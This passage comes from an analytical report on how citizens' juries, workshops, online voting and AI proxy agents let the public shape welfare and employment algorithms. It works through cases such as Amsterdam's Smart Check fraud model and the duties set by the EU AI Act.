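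The kidney and rehabilitation scenarios both concern who gets help, but almost all jurors gave up the explanation in the kidney scenario, while 28 of 36 wanted at least a partial one in the rehabilitation scenario. They reasoned that patients can't change the medical facts, whereas applicants and offenders can use an explanation to challenge the decision, do better next time or check for bias. Both points partly apply to a job-seeker's score. The Austrian shop assistant can't change her age, but she could dispute a wrong entry about care duties.

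The ICO and the Turing Institute acknowledge that the question may have posed a false choice between accuracy and explanation, since developers can find ways to explain highly accurate systems. The choice was probably false for job-seekers, because one of the Swedish employment service's simpler models was more accurate than its neural network. Jurors who had seen those test results would have had no reason to give up the explanation.

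### A Brussels jury on rationing electricity

Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026), in *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, describe a more recent jury on an AI system that would decide which Brussels households get electricity during a shortage. The system was hypothetical, but it would have to allocate a scarce resource, much as an employment service does.

After campaigns online and in the street, 100 people volunteered, and the organisers chose 20 of them by a lottery that balanced their characteristics. The organisers paid the jurors, but attendance fell from 14 at the first of three eight-hour weekend sessions to 12 at the second and nine at the third. A computer scientist and a legal scholar served as experts. The jurors ranked types of household and wrote short stories about a good or bad future with the system, and an image generator illustrated the stories.

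They ended with seven principles, including that the system must guarantee everyone's primary needs, favour disadvantaged people, collect as little data as possible and take users' objections into account. These are hard to follow all at once, because favouring disadvantaged households requires sensitive data on which households are poor or ill.

Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that the list closely resembles the abstract principles experts write. They attribute this partly to the early stage of the project. Jurors kept asking what data the system would use and how it would decide, and the researchers had no answers. In Vienna, by contrast, Group B could argue about care duties because its members had the AMS algorithm's features in front of them.

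The researchers had also told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should ration electricity at all, because the project was about AI. One juror complained afterwards that there had been "no debate about if AI is necessary". The seven principles therefore don't show that the jurors approved of such a system. Some of their discussion suggested instead that certain dilemmas may be too complex for AI to resolve.

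### A Norwegian workshop on three imagined services

In 2025, the Norwegian Board of Technology (Teknologirådet) invited 26 randomly selected people to discuss three fictional systems: a digital companion for pregnant women, a personalised AI psychologist and a tool for predicting which young people need help. The participants talked in five groups, each with a moderator from the Board, and filled in a survey.

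They gave the authorities eight pieces of advice. Three are especially relevant to employment services: start where the consequences are small, be cautious with predictive analytics, and use the resources that AI frees up to improve services. The AMS algorithm would have fit poorly with the first two, because it predicted people's chances of finding work to decide who could get costly training. The Austrian ministry's hope of saving staff and money also fits poorly with the third.

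The advice is less clear about NAV's idea of predicting how long people will be on sick leave. The consequence, an invitation to a meeting, is small, but the method is predictive. A fourth case about job-seekers might have shown whether the consequence or the method mattered more to the participants. The Board mentions finding a job as a situation where AI may play a significant role.

### How online votes become opinion groups

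Finland's innovation fund, Sitra, reached far more people in September 2025 with a platform called Voxit. Participants saw short statements about AI in public services and clicked to agree, disagree or skip. They could also propose their own statements. In just over three weeks, 6,429 people cast 352,929 votes on 194 statements.

The platform groups people who vote alike. In this made-up example with four people, 1 means agree, −1 means disagree and 0 means skip.

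| | I would share my data for easier access | AI should assess my risk of illness | AI must not decide about livelihoods | A human must take responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aino | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Eero | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Liisa | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mikko | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The distance between two people is the sum of the differences between their votes. Aino and Eero differ by 1, and so do Liisa and Mikko. But Aino differs from Liisa by 6 and from Mikko by 5, and Eero differs from Liisa by 5 and from Mikko by 4. The four therefore fall into two pairs.

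The last column doesn't affect the grouping, because everyone agrees on that statement. Groups of this kind reflect only what divides people, so two clearly separate groups may still agree on most things. The grouping also depends on the choice of statements. If the list had contained three versions of the statement about illness, disagreement about illness would have counted three times.

Voxit also has to handle missing votes. It groups only people who cast at least seven votes, which excluded 27% of participants. Even so, if two people each vote on seven statements picked at random from 194, there is about a three-in-four chance that they have no statement in common. The software can then compare them only indirectly, through people who voted more.

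Voxit sorted the rest into 3,799 "AI-cautious" and 868 "AI-positive" participants. The table lists five of the statements, in shortened form, and the share of each group that agreed with each one.

| Statement | AI-positive | AI-cautious |
|---|---|---|
| A human must review AI's part in a decision and take responsibility | 88% | 91% |
| Public services need a thorough assessment before they introduce AI tools | 69% | 95% |
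| AI must not make decisions affecting livelihood, legal protection or health | 45% | 90% |
| I would give a public-service AI my personal data for easier access | 69% | 9% |
| I would like a personal AI doctor on my phone | 63% | 9% |

Sitra was surprised by how little polarisation there was. Across both groups, 96% wanted the right to know what data AI has collected about them. 88% rejected the idea that they don't need to know whether a human or a machine made a decision about them, for example at Kela, the Finnish benefits agency. Participants disagreed most sharply about health and personal data.

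Members of the AI-positive group voted more, so the overall percentages slightly overrepresent their views. They made up 19% of the people in the two groups but cast 29% of the votes on whether AI may decide about livelihoods. Overall, 77% of voters agreed that it must not. Weighting the groups by size would raise this to about 82%.

The size of the groups also depends on the method. When an analyst sorted the same discussion differently, 38% came out as optimists, 38% as sceptics and 24% as "critical adopters", who use AI but want strict rules for it. Sitra warns that many people could belong in more than one group. Sitra also wasn't aiming for a representative sample, and both of Voxit's groups had a relatively high share of people with higher education.

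Voters don't have to give reasons or answer objections, though Sitra calls the online voting a discussion. The average participant cast 55 votes, which would take about nine minutes at ten seconds each. More than a thousand people voted only once.

### AI agents that stand in for citizens

Most people won't spend even nine minutes on every policy question, so researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago tested AI agents that take part on people's behalf. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 746 Americans helped to divide budgets among priorities in AI safety, a subject not closely related to welfare. Each person tried three procedures and rated their satisfaction with each out of 10.

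- **Taking part directly (7.6):** the person discussed the budget with four AI agents.
- **Sending an agent (6.9):** an AI agent interviewed the person, then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents.
- **A single AI (6.1):** one AI interviewed the person and wrote the budget by itself.

The paper's headline figure is that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and taking part directly. This matches the results of one questionnaire, but in the ratings above, agents closed only a little over half of the gap. None of the three discussions included a second human, so the experiment can't show how using an agent compares with sitting on a jury. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to compare agents with a discussion among people.

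The obvious objection to simulated opinion is that it isn't participation. One person felt they had "no agency in the discussion", and another that their agent had been "steamrolled". People who send an agent also miss the chance to answer an argument or explain what the agent got wrong. They may still learn something, since participants changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 percentage points after sending an agent, almost as much as the 15.4 points after taking part directly.

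The objection is stronger when the agent is not based on a real person. Anthis and colleagues developed their system using invented people, and in open-ended discussions the agents representing them agreed as early as they could. Real people can be harder to satisfy, as Group D in Vienna was. An invented claimant might well describe paying her rent early to make her bank balance look lower, as Indra did in Rotterdam, but this would not be evidence that any real claimant had done so.

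Agents could also create new inequalities. In 5,947 simulated discussions, agents had more influence on the budget when instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and some AI models had more influence than others. A claimant who doesn't know this could lose out to someone who does. But an agent might also help people like the Viennese job-seekers who stopped talking in their groups. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify people's contributions rather than replace them.

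### How organisers shape the result

*Researching Public Trust in Datafication* (Kennedy, Steedman and Jones, 2022) gives the clearest account of an expert's influence. In summer 2019, the three researchers ran a one-day jury in the UK with 12 people, who had to agree on criteria for ethical, just and trusted data-driven systems. Kennedy and Jones served as the experts and Steedman facilitated.

The jurors first drew up 11 criteria by themselves. Kennedy then presented five benefits and five risks. Most of the questions that followed were about the last risk, that people defer to computers because they seem objective. Immediately afterwards, the jurors added six criteria, four of them directly related to this risk. None of the six made the top five when jurors ranked the list individually before lunch. But when the group agreed on a final five at the end of the day, one was that there should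 always be "human fail-safes".

The timing is good evidence that the talk changed what the jurors discussed, but weaker evidence that it put human fail-safes on the final list. The British jurors might have chosen these without the talk. The RSA's jurors had insisted on human involvement the year before, and large majorities of both Finnish groups later did too, although Kennedy and colleagues believe that earlier research had not identified this preference.

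Jurors are supposed to learn from experts, but their influence becomes a problem if a different last slide would have changed the jury's recommendation. To test this, the researchers would have needed a second jury that heard the risks in another order.

Facilitators also have influence. Steedman put the jurors' ideas into words for the list, often after someone had been thinking aloud. RSA staff summarised each session, and the jurors approved or corrected the summary at the next one. The RSA now suggests that jurors could keep their own records.

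### Whether the remedies worked

Kennedy tried to give a balanced talk that covered as many benefits as risks, but one risk still dominated the questions. She and her colleagues doubt that organisers can ever remove such effects. They published their slides and notes so that others could judge them.

The ICO's organisers went further by having three independent people check all the material for bias towards accuracy or explanations, and the staff who ran the juries did not analyse what jurors had said. These precautions probably made the presentation fairer, but jurors still had to choose between accuracy and explanation. Kennedy and colleagues point out that the ICO conceded jurors may have trusted the accuracy of AI too readily because the juries did not dwell on its limitations.

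Manchester and Coventry each held the same citizens' jury, with 18 jurors and four scenarios. The two juries voted similarly on three scenarios, which suggests that those results did not depend on which jurors took part. On shortlisting job applicants, 14 Coventry jurors chose the middle system, while Manchester's jurors split evenly, with six choosing each of the three systems. Coventry's result alone would have looked like a clear verdict. If the same 36 votes were divided between the cities at random, a gap this wide would occur about 2% of the time. One such gap is less surprising when four scenarios are compared, but jurors in each city had also spent days talking to one another, which may have influenced their votes.

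In Brussels, an outside organisation ran the jury to keep it neutral. But the facilitators still followed the researchers' instructions to discourage debate about whether to use AI, which was the most important restriction on the discussion.

In Finland, citizens wrote most of the statements, so the organisers had much less control over the wording, but moderators chose which statements to accept. They accepted 171 of the more than 560 that people proposed. They rejected duplicates, as well as many statements about AI's wider effects on society, to keep the discussion on public services.

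The RSA held separate workshops on facial recognition for more than 20 young people from ethnic minorities, most of them men, because minority views can be overlooked in a jury that resembles the population. One participant said it is "easy to say 70 percent if you're never at risk of being stopped". Someone who has never claimed a benefit may likewise find it easy to accept a system that is right 70% of the time.

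For *Participatory AI in marginalized communities*, el Moussaoui (2023) held discussions of public-sector algorithms in community centres in poorer Dutch neighbourhoods, introducing the subject with simple examples such as telling cats from dogs. He found that residents contributed perspectives that developers would otherwise miss. But few centres were willing to host him, and language was a barrier.

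### Choosing a format

The table compares the formats using the examples above and the Norwegian Deliberative Poll.

| Format | Depth | Reach | Main costs | Inclusion of claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' jury | One to five days, with experts to question | 9 to 36 people | Pay, experts, facilitators and months of preparation | Very few unless organisers reserve seats |
| Workshop | Guided discussion of a few cases | About 20 to 30 people | Moderators and prepared cases | Good if organisers go to them |
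| Deliberative Poll | Five hours, with experts to question | 207 people | Thousands of invitations, experts and a platform | In proportion to who accepts |
| Online voting | Minutes, without discussion | 6,429 people | Publicity, moderation and a platform | Open to all, but easy to lose in the average |
| AI agents | A short interview | 746 people | Recruitment and computing | Only if an agent interviews them |

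In-depth deliberation is expensive. The ICO's 36 jurors received £500 each, or £18,000 altogether, not counting the cost of experts, facilitators and rooms. The payments may have helped keep jurors involved, since all 36 voted on every scenario, whereas fewer than half of those selected in Brussels were there at the end. But the Brussels jury also ran over several weekends, so pay may not explain the difference.

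Small groups chosen to resemble the population are a poor way to hear from job-seekers. If 5% of adults are looking for work, a randomly drawn jury of 18 has about a 40% chance of including none of them. The ICO may have unintentionally included more job-seekers than a random draw would, since it recruited 32 of its 36 jurors through a job website and 14 were not in work, although some of those were probably retired. Online voting would reach hundreds of job-seekers, but their answers could be identified only if the platform asked about employment and reported them separately.

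An agency with enough money could combine formats. For a system like the AMS algorithm, it could first use online voting to find out which features and uses people disagree about, with separate results for job-seekers. A jury with half its seats reserved for job-seekers could then spend several days discussing those disagreements, with information on the weights, the error rates and the consequences of being placed in each group. A second jury given the same material would show how far the conclusions depended on who the jurors were.

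## What weight lay conclusions should have and what public bodies do with them

A citizens' jury ends with a list of recommendations, and the agency receiving the list can follow, dispute or ignore it. How free the agency should be to choose depends partly on why the public should have a say.

### Why ask the public

The most general argument for giving weight to lay conclusions is that people should have a say in the rules that bind them. A job-seeker can't switch to another public employment service, so she has a stronger claim to influence its software than a customer has to influence a shop's.

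In *AI for the public*, Züger and Asghari (2023) similarly argue that nobody can determine in advance what serves the public interest, so each project has to establish it through a democratic process. They require a public justification, a commitment to equality, deliberation or co-design, technical safeguards and openness to outside checks. One of their test cases is SyRI, a Dutch system that combined data from many agencies to find likely welfare fraud. The government kept its risk model secret, and a court in The Hague stopped the system in 2020. On this account, a system needs both safeguards and discussion outside the agency, however accurate its model is.

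Two further arguments for giving weight to lay conclusions are that choosing features and cut-offs involves value judgements that statisticians have no special right to make, and that the people affected know things about their lives that official records miss.

These arguments justify different things. If people deserve a say because the rules bind them, they deserve it even when they can't tell the agency anything new. If the agency consults them for their knowledge, it must hear them but can overrule them when its data show they are wrong. The argument about values doesn't entitle claimants to more say than taxpayers, who have values too. An agency that reserves half of a jury's seats for job-seekers therefore has to justify this with the other two arguments.

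### Himmelreich's objections

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes broad public participation in governing AI. He doubts that such participation is needed for legitimacy, since many decisions about AI don't require democratic approval. This is a fair point about software that recommends films, but an agency that withholds a training course or stops a benefit is exercising state power.

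His objection that participation duplicates existing institutions is harder to dismiss. Parliaments pass the laws that agencies work under, ministers answer for the agencies, and courts check what they do. Austria's data protection authority, two courts and the Ombudsman Board all dealt with the AMS algorithm. But the court cases were about whether the AMS could use such a model, not where a cut-off should go. That was up to the AMS, whose board has seats for government, employers and employees but none for job-seekers. Existing institutions may have the authority to settle such questions but never use it.

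Himmelreich also argues that participation takes so many resources that it creates new injustices. People with time and education find it easiest to take part, and graduates were overrepresented even in Norway's Deliberative Poll. Paying participants and reserving seats reduce this problem but add to the cost. Still, the ICO paid its 36 jurors £18,000 in total, while Amsterdam spent more than half a million euros on a welfare-fraud model it then abandoned.

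He also worries that participants will miss moral problems that don't catch their attention. For example, Vienna's Group B condemned the gender weights without discussing that a lower score could bring more help. Experts overlook things too, such as the fact that the American housing algorithm can miss ill people who have stopped going to hospital.

Finally, Himmelreich thinks that giving people a say over AI is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead them to demand it. A jury can move a cut-off, for example, but it can't create more course places. He would rather make the administration itself more democratic. Some members of the public might agree, since Germans in the conjoint experiments gave up stakeholder involvement for more effective algorithms. But an administration can hardly become more democratic without listening to the people it serves, so the disagreement is partly about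 how formally it should listen.

### Advice, decoration and binding power

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn against "participation-washing", in which a brief consultation makes a project look legitimate without changing it. Even a sincere organiser can end up doing this if the agency has signed the contract before the jury meets.

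Most of Himmelreich's objections are much weaker against advice than against binding power. An agency that asks for advice remains responsible for the decision and can check a jury's claims before acting on them. A binding verdict needs a stronger justification because nobody elected the jury and voters can't remove it, particularly if few of those invited came. Mistakes also matter more when the verdict is binding, since officials couldn't correct an oversight like Group B's.

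Participation takes much the same resources whether citizens give advice or reach a binding verdict. The criticism that it is merely decorative applies mainly to advice, because an agency can't easily ignore a binding verdict.

An agency can reduce the risk that consulting the public is only for show without giving up the decision. It can promise beforehand to answer every recommendation in writing, with reasons for those it rejects. It could also agree to pause a project if the people affected object, until elected politicians have debated the objection. Claimants could then delay a system, but the final decision would stay with politicians whom voters can remove.

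### Arnstein's ladder

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), Sherry Arnstein, a former US government adviser on the subject, ranked forms of participation by how much power they give people. The two lowest of her eight rungs are manipulation and therapy, in which officials only try to win people over or "cure" them of their objections. She regarded the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism, and only the top three as real power.

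| Rung | What people get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Information, with no way to influence the decision | Dutch algorithm registers |
| Consultation | A hearing, with no promise that it will matter | Government calls for comments on AI |
| Placation | A right to advise, while officials decide | Amsterdam's Participation Council |
| Partnership | A share in the decision | A food charity's algorithm in Pittsburgh |
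| Delegated power | The main say over a programme | No clear case in welfare algorithms |
| Citizen control | Full management of a programme | No clear case in welfare algorithms |

*WeBuildAI* (Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes the Pittsburgh case, in which donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff built models of how they would share out food donations, and the algorithm combined the models' votes. Few projects go this far. Most participatory AI only informs or consults people, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026). The Vienna groups' votes were hypothetical, so their exercise does not reach even that level of participation.

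The ladder measures only power. A partnership with 20 graduates could serve claimants worse than a careful survey of claimants. An agency may also let people influence a system's features while refusing to reconsider whether the system should exist, as happened in Amsterdam.

### Smart Check and the benefit recipients who opposed it

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker screens the application and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. The applicant may also wait longer for money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

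In 2019, the city began designing Smart Check to take over the screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a larger share of faulty applications, spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. The model calculated a risk score from 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers left out gender, nationality and postcode. They trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and chose a type of model whose calculations people can follow.

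In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. "We wanted to know, is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" recalls Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member.

After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. The city published the council's reasons in an account of the project on openresearch.amsterdam. The council considered it discriminatory to treat features such as year of birth as signs of fraud. It found the use of personal data disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

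The developers removed age and some other features and continued the project. This addressed part of the first objection, but changing the features could not address the second. The 3% figure is a good argument against a fraud detector, but Smart Check was also meant to catch honest mistakes, which can later leave a claimant in debt. To answer the council, the city needed to show how many such debts the model would prevent and how many needless investigations it would cause.

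### Fair by which measure?

In May 2022, the city tested the first model on about a year of recent applications and found it biased against migrants and men. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the figures for nationality, which depend on what is counted.

| Measure | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 100 applicants | 35 | 53 |
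| Wrongly flagged, per 100 applicants | 14 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 40% | 33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the third measure and everyone else on the others. The city chose to equalise the second measure so that wrongful investigations would burden each group equally.

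The figures imply that about 47% of Dutch applications and 60% of others in this data needed investigating. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of all applications in each group, it would pass the city's test, but a foreign applicant with nothing to investigate would have about a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one. When the groups differ in this way, a model that wrongly flags anyone can't equalise all four measures. Benefit recipients could have discussed which measure matters most, which is a question of values, but their council had stopped taking part two months before the test.

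The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among non-Western applicants, they gave less weight to cases that had needed investigation and more to those that hadn't, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The new model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups, although the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

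### The pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. This time, it wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others.

Accounts of the model's performance conflict. Pulitzer Center reports that it flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports published the aggregate data behind the journalists' analysis, so their version is easier to check. The journalists suspect that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flag only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the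 cut-off, but the reversal of the bias was harder to explain.

The city called the bias analysis inconclusive, which is understandable with so few applications. Assuming half of the applicants were women, a 22% gap would arise by chance about one time in six if the model wrongly flagged 10% of men, but only about one time in thirty if it wrongly flagged 20%.

In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who was advising the city, recommended ending the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it because the city couldn't rule out discrimination. The project manager would have liked another 12 months. The elected city council backed Groot Wassink the following April.

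### How far the recipients' objection counted

openresearch.amsterdam concludes that citizen participation played a "crucial role". That is true of the choice of features. But the Participation Council had asked the city to end the project, and the city ran the pilot anyway. Twenty months passed between the council's advice and Groot Wassink's decision, for which he also had test results and an expert's recommendation. Nobody can say how much the recipients' letter contributed. Arnstein's word "placation" fits, because the council was entitled to advise and the city decided which parts of the advice to use.

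A veto would have ended the project in March 2022 and spared applicants the pilot. But the city might then never have tested its caseworkers. After the pilot, it returned to a process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. That finding did not surprise van der Vliet, who said recipients had always called the old process discriminatory.

This case could support two of Himmelreich's objections. Recipients wanted the city to deal with the cost of living, the paperwork and officials' distrust of them, and a consultation about an algorithm gave them little influence over any of these. Elected politicians, not the Participation Council, ended the project. However, existing institutions can't exercise their authority over a system they don't know about, and members of the city council learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had set for the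 start of the pilot.

### Government consultations in three countries

Amsterdam at least approached the people affected. National governments often just publish a document and invite comments. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares three such consultations on AI policy, none specifically about welfare.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | Roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | AI models with openly available weights |
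| Open for | Nine weeks in 2023 | Nine days in 2024 | Five weeks in 2024 |
| Responses | 510 | 73 | 326 |
| Largest groups | Individuals 36%, firms 24% | Academia 58%, private sector 25% | Individuals 74%, firms 9% |

(The Australian shares cover the 447 published responses.)

The consultations drew roughly one response for every 50,000 Australians, 700,000 Colombians or one million Americans. The Colombian ministry did not attach the draft roadmap to its call for comments, and one respondent had trouble finding it. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions. Australia made more effort, holding a virtual town hall for 345 people and smaller meetings. Its consultation also coincided with the official report on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal may have made people more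 willing to take part.

Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, and the roadmap had the same structure and content as the draft. The ministry told the researchers that it had carefully analysed the comments and used them to refine the text. The American agency mentioned the comments in its report but did not show how they had influenced it. Australia published a response that linked people's concerns to planned measures, and it set up a temporary expert group.

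Aaronson and Moreno conclude that none of the three governments was really responsive. This seems harsh on Australia, which did explain what it would do, although a group of experts gives lay people no further say. The study is also a better guide to whether governments explained their decisions than to whether the public influenced them, since officials may change their minds without recording why.

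A more responsive government would not necessarily have been more democratic, because doing whatever these respondents wanted would have meant following the few people who happened to hear of the consultation and had time to answer. A government should consider the arguments in their comments rather than count the comments as votes.

### What the law requires

No general EU rule requires an agency to hold a citizens' jury before it scores job-seekers. The EU's AI Act mainly requires agencies to inform, assess and explain. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services.

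Smart Check would probably count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The AMS algorithm is less certain, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some uses of logistic regression from the definition of AI. Software that only applies rules written by people may also fall outside the Act, although Austria's miscalculated benefits came from such a rule. *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, warns that the Act's broad definitions could create loopholes.

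| Duty | Must the public take part? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them (AI Act, Article 26) | No | 2 December 2027 |
| Assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the system (AI Act, Article 27) | No, but the agency may involve those affected | 2 December 2027 |
| Explain the system's role in a decision on request (AI Act, Article 86) | No | 2 August 2026, on the most direct reading |
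| Seek the views of those affected when assessing data protection risks (GDPR, Article 35) | Only "where appropriate" | May 2018 |
| Let benefit recipients advise on welfare policy (Dutch Participation Act) | Yes, as advisers | 2015 |

Articles 26 and 27 were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. Public authorities that are already using such a system when the rules take effect have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless they significantly change its design before then.

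Under Article 27, an agency's fundamental rights impact assessment must describe how the agency will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong. The Act's preamble suggests that agencies could involve representatives of affected groups, but does not require them to. In November 2026, the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for these assessments, which anyone can comment on until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*).

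Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them and of the system's role in it. It also covers decisions a caseworker makes based on a score, which the GDPR article at issue in the AMS case generally doesn't. Article 86 has not been postponed, so it should already apply. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk has been postponed, so an agency could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027.

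The difference between a duty and a right matters to claimants. Gaikwad and colleagues point out that North Carolina directs its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but gives those people no enforceable right. US federal agencies had similar instructions from 2024 until a memorandum in April 2025 dropped the notification requirement.

Even an enforceable right to an explanation may not be enough to challenge a decision. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) examined 168 legal disputes over algorithms. Among the resolved disputes, people who obtained some evidence of how the system behaved won 101 of 109, and those who obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this doesn't prove the evidence led to the wins, since people with stronger cases may also be more likely to obtain it.

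The clearest duty to involve the public comes from ordinary welfare law. The Dutch Participation Act requires municipalities to let benefit recipients or their representatives advise on policy at an early stage, whether or not the policy involves an algorithm, but municipalities do not have to follow the advice.
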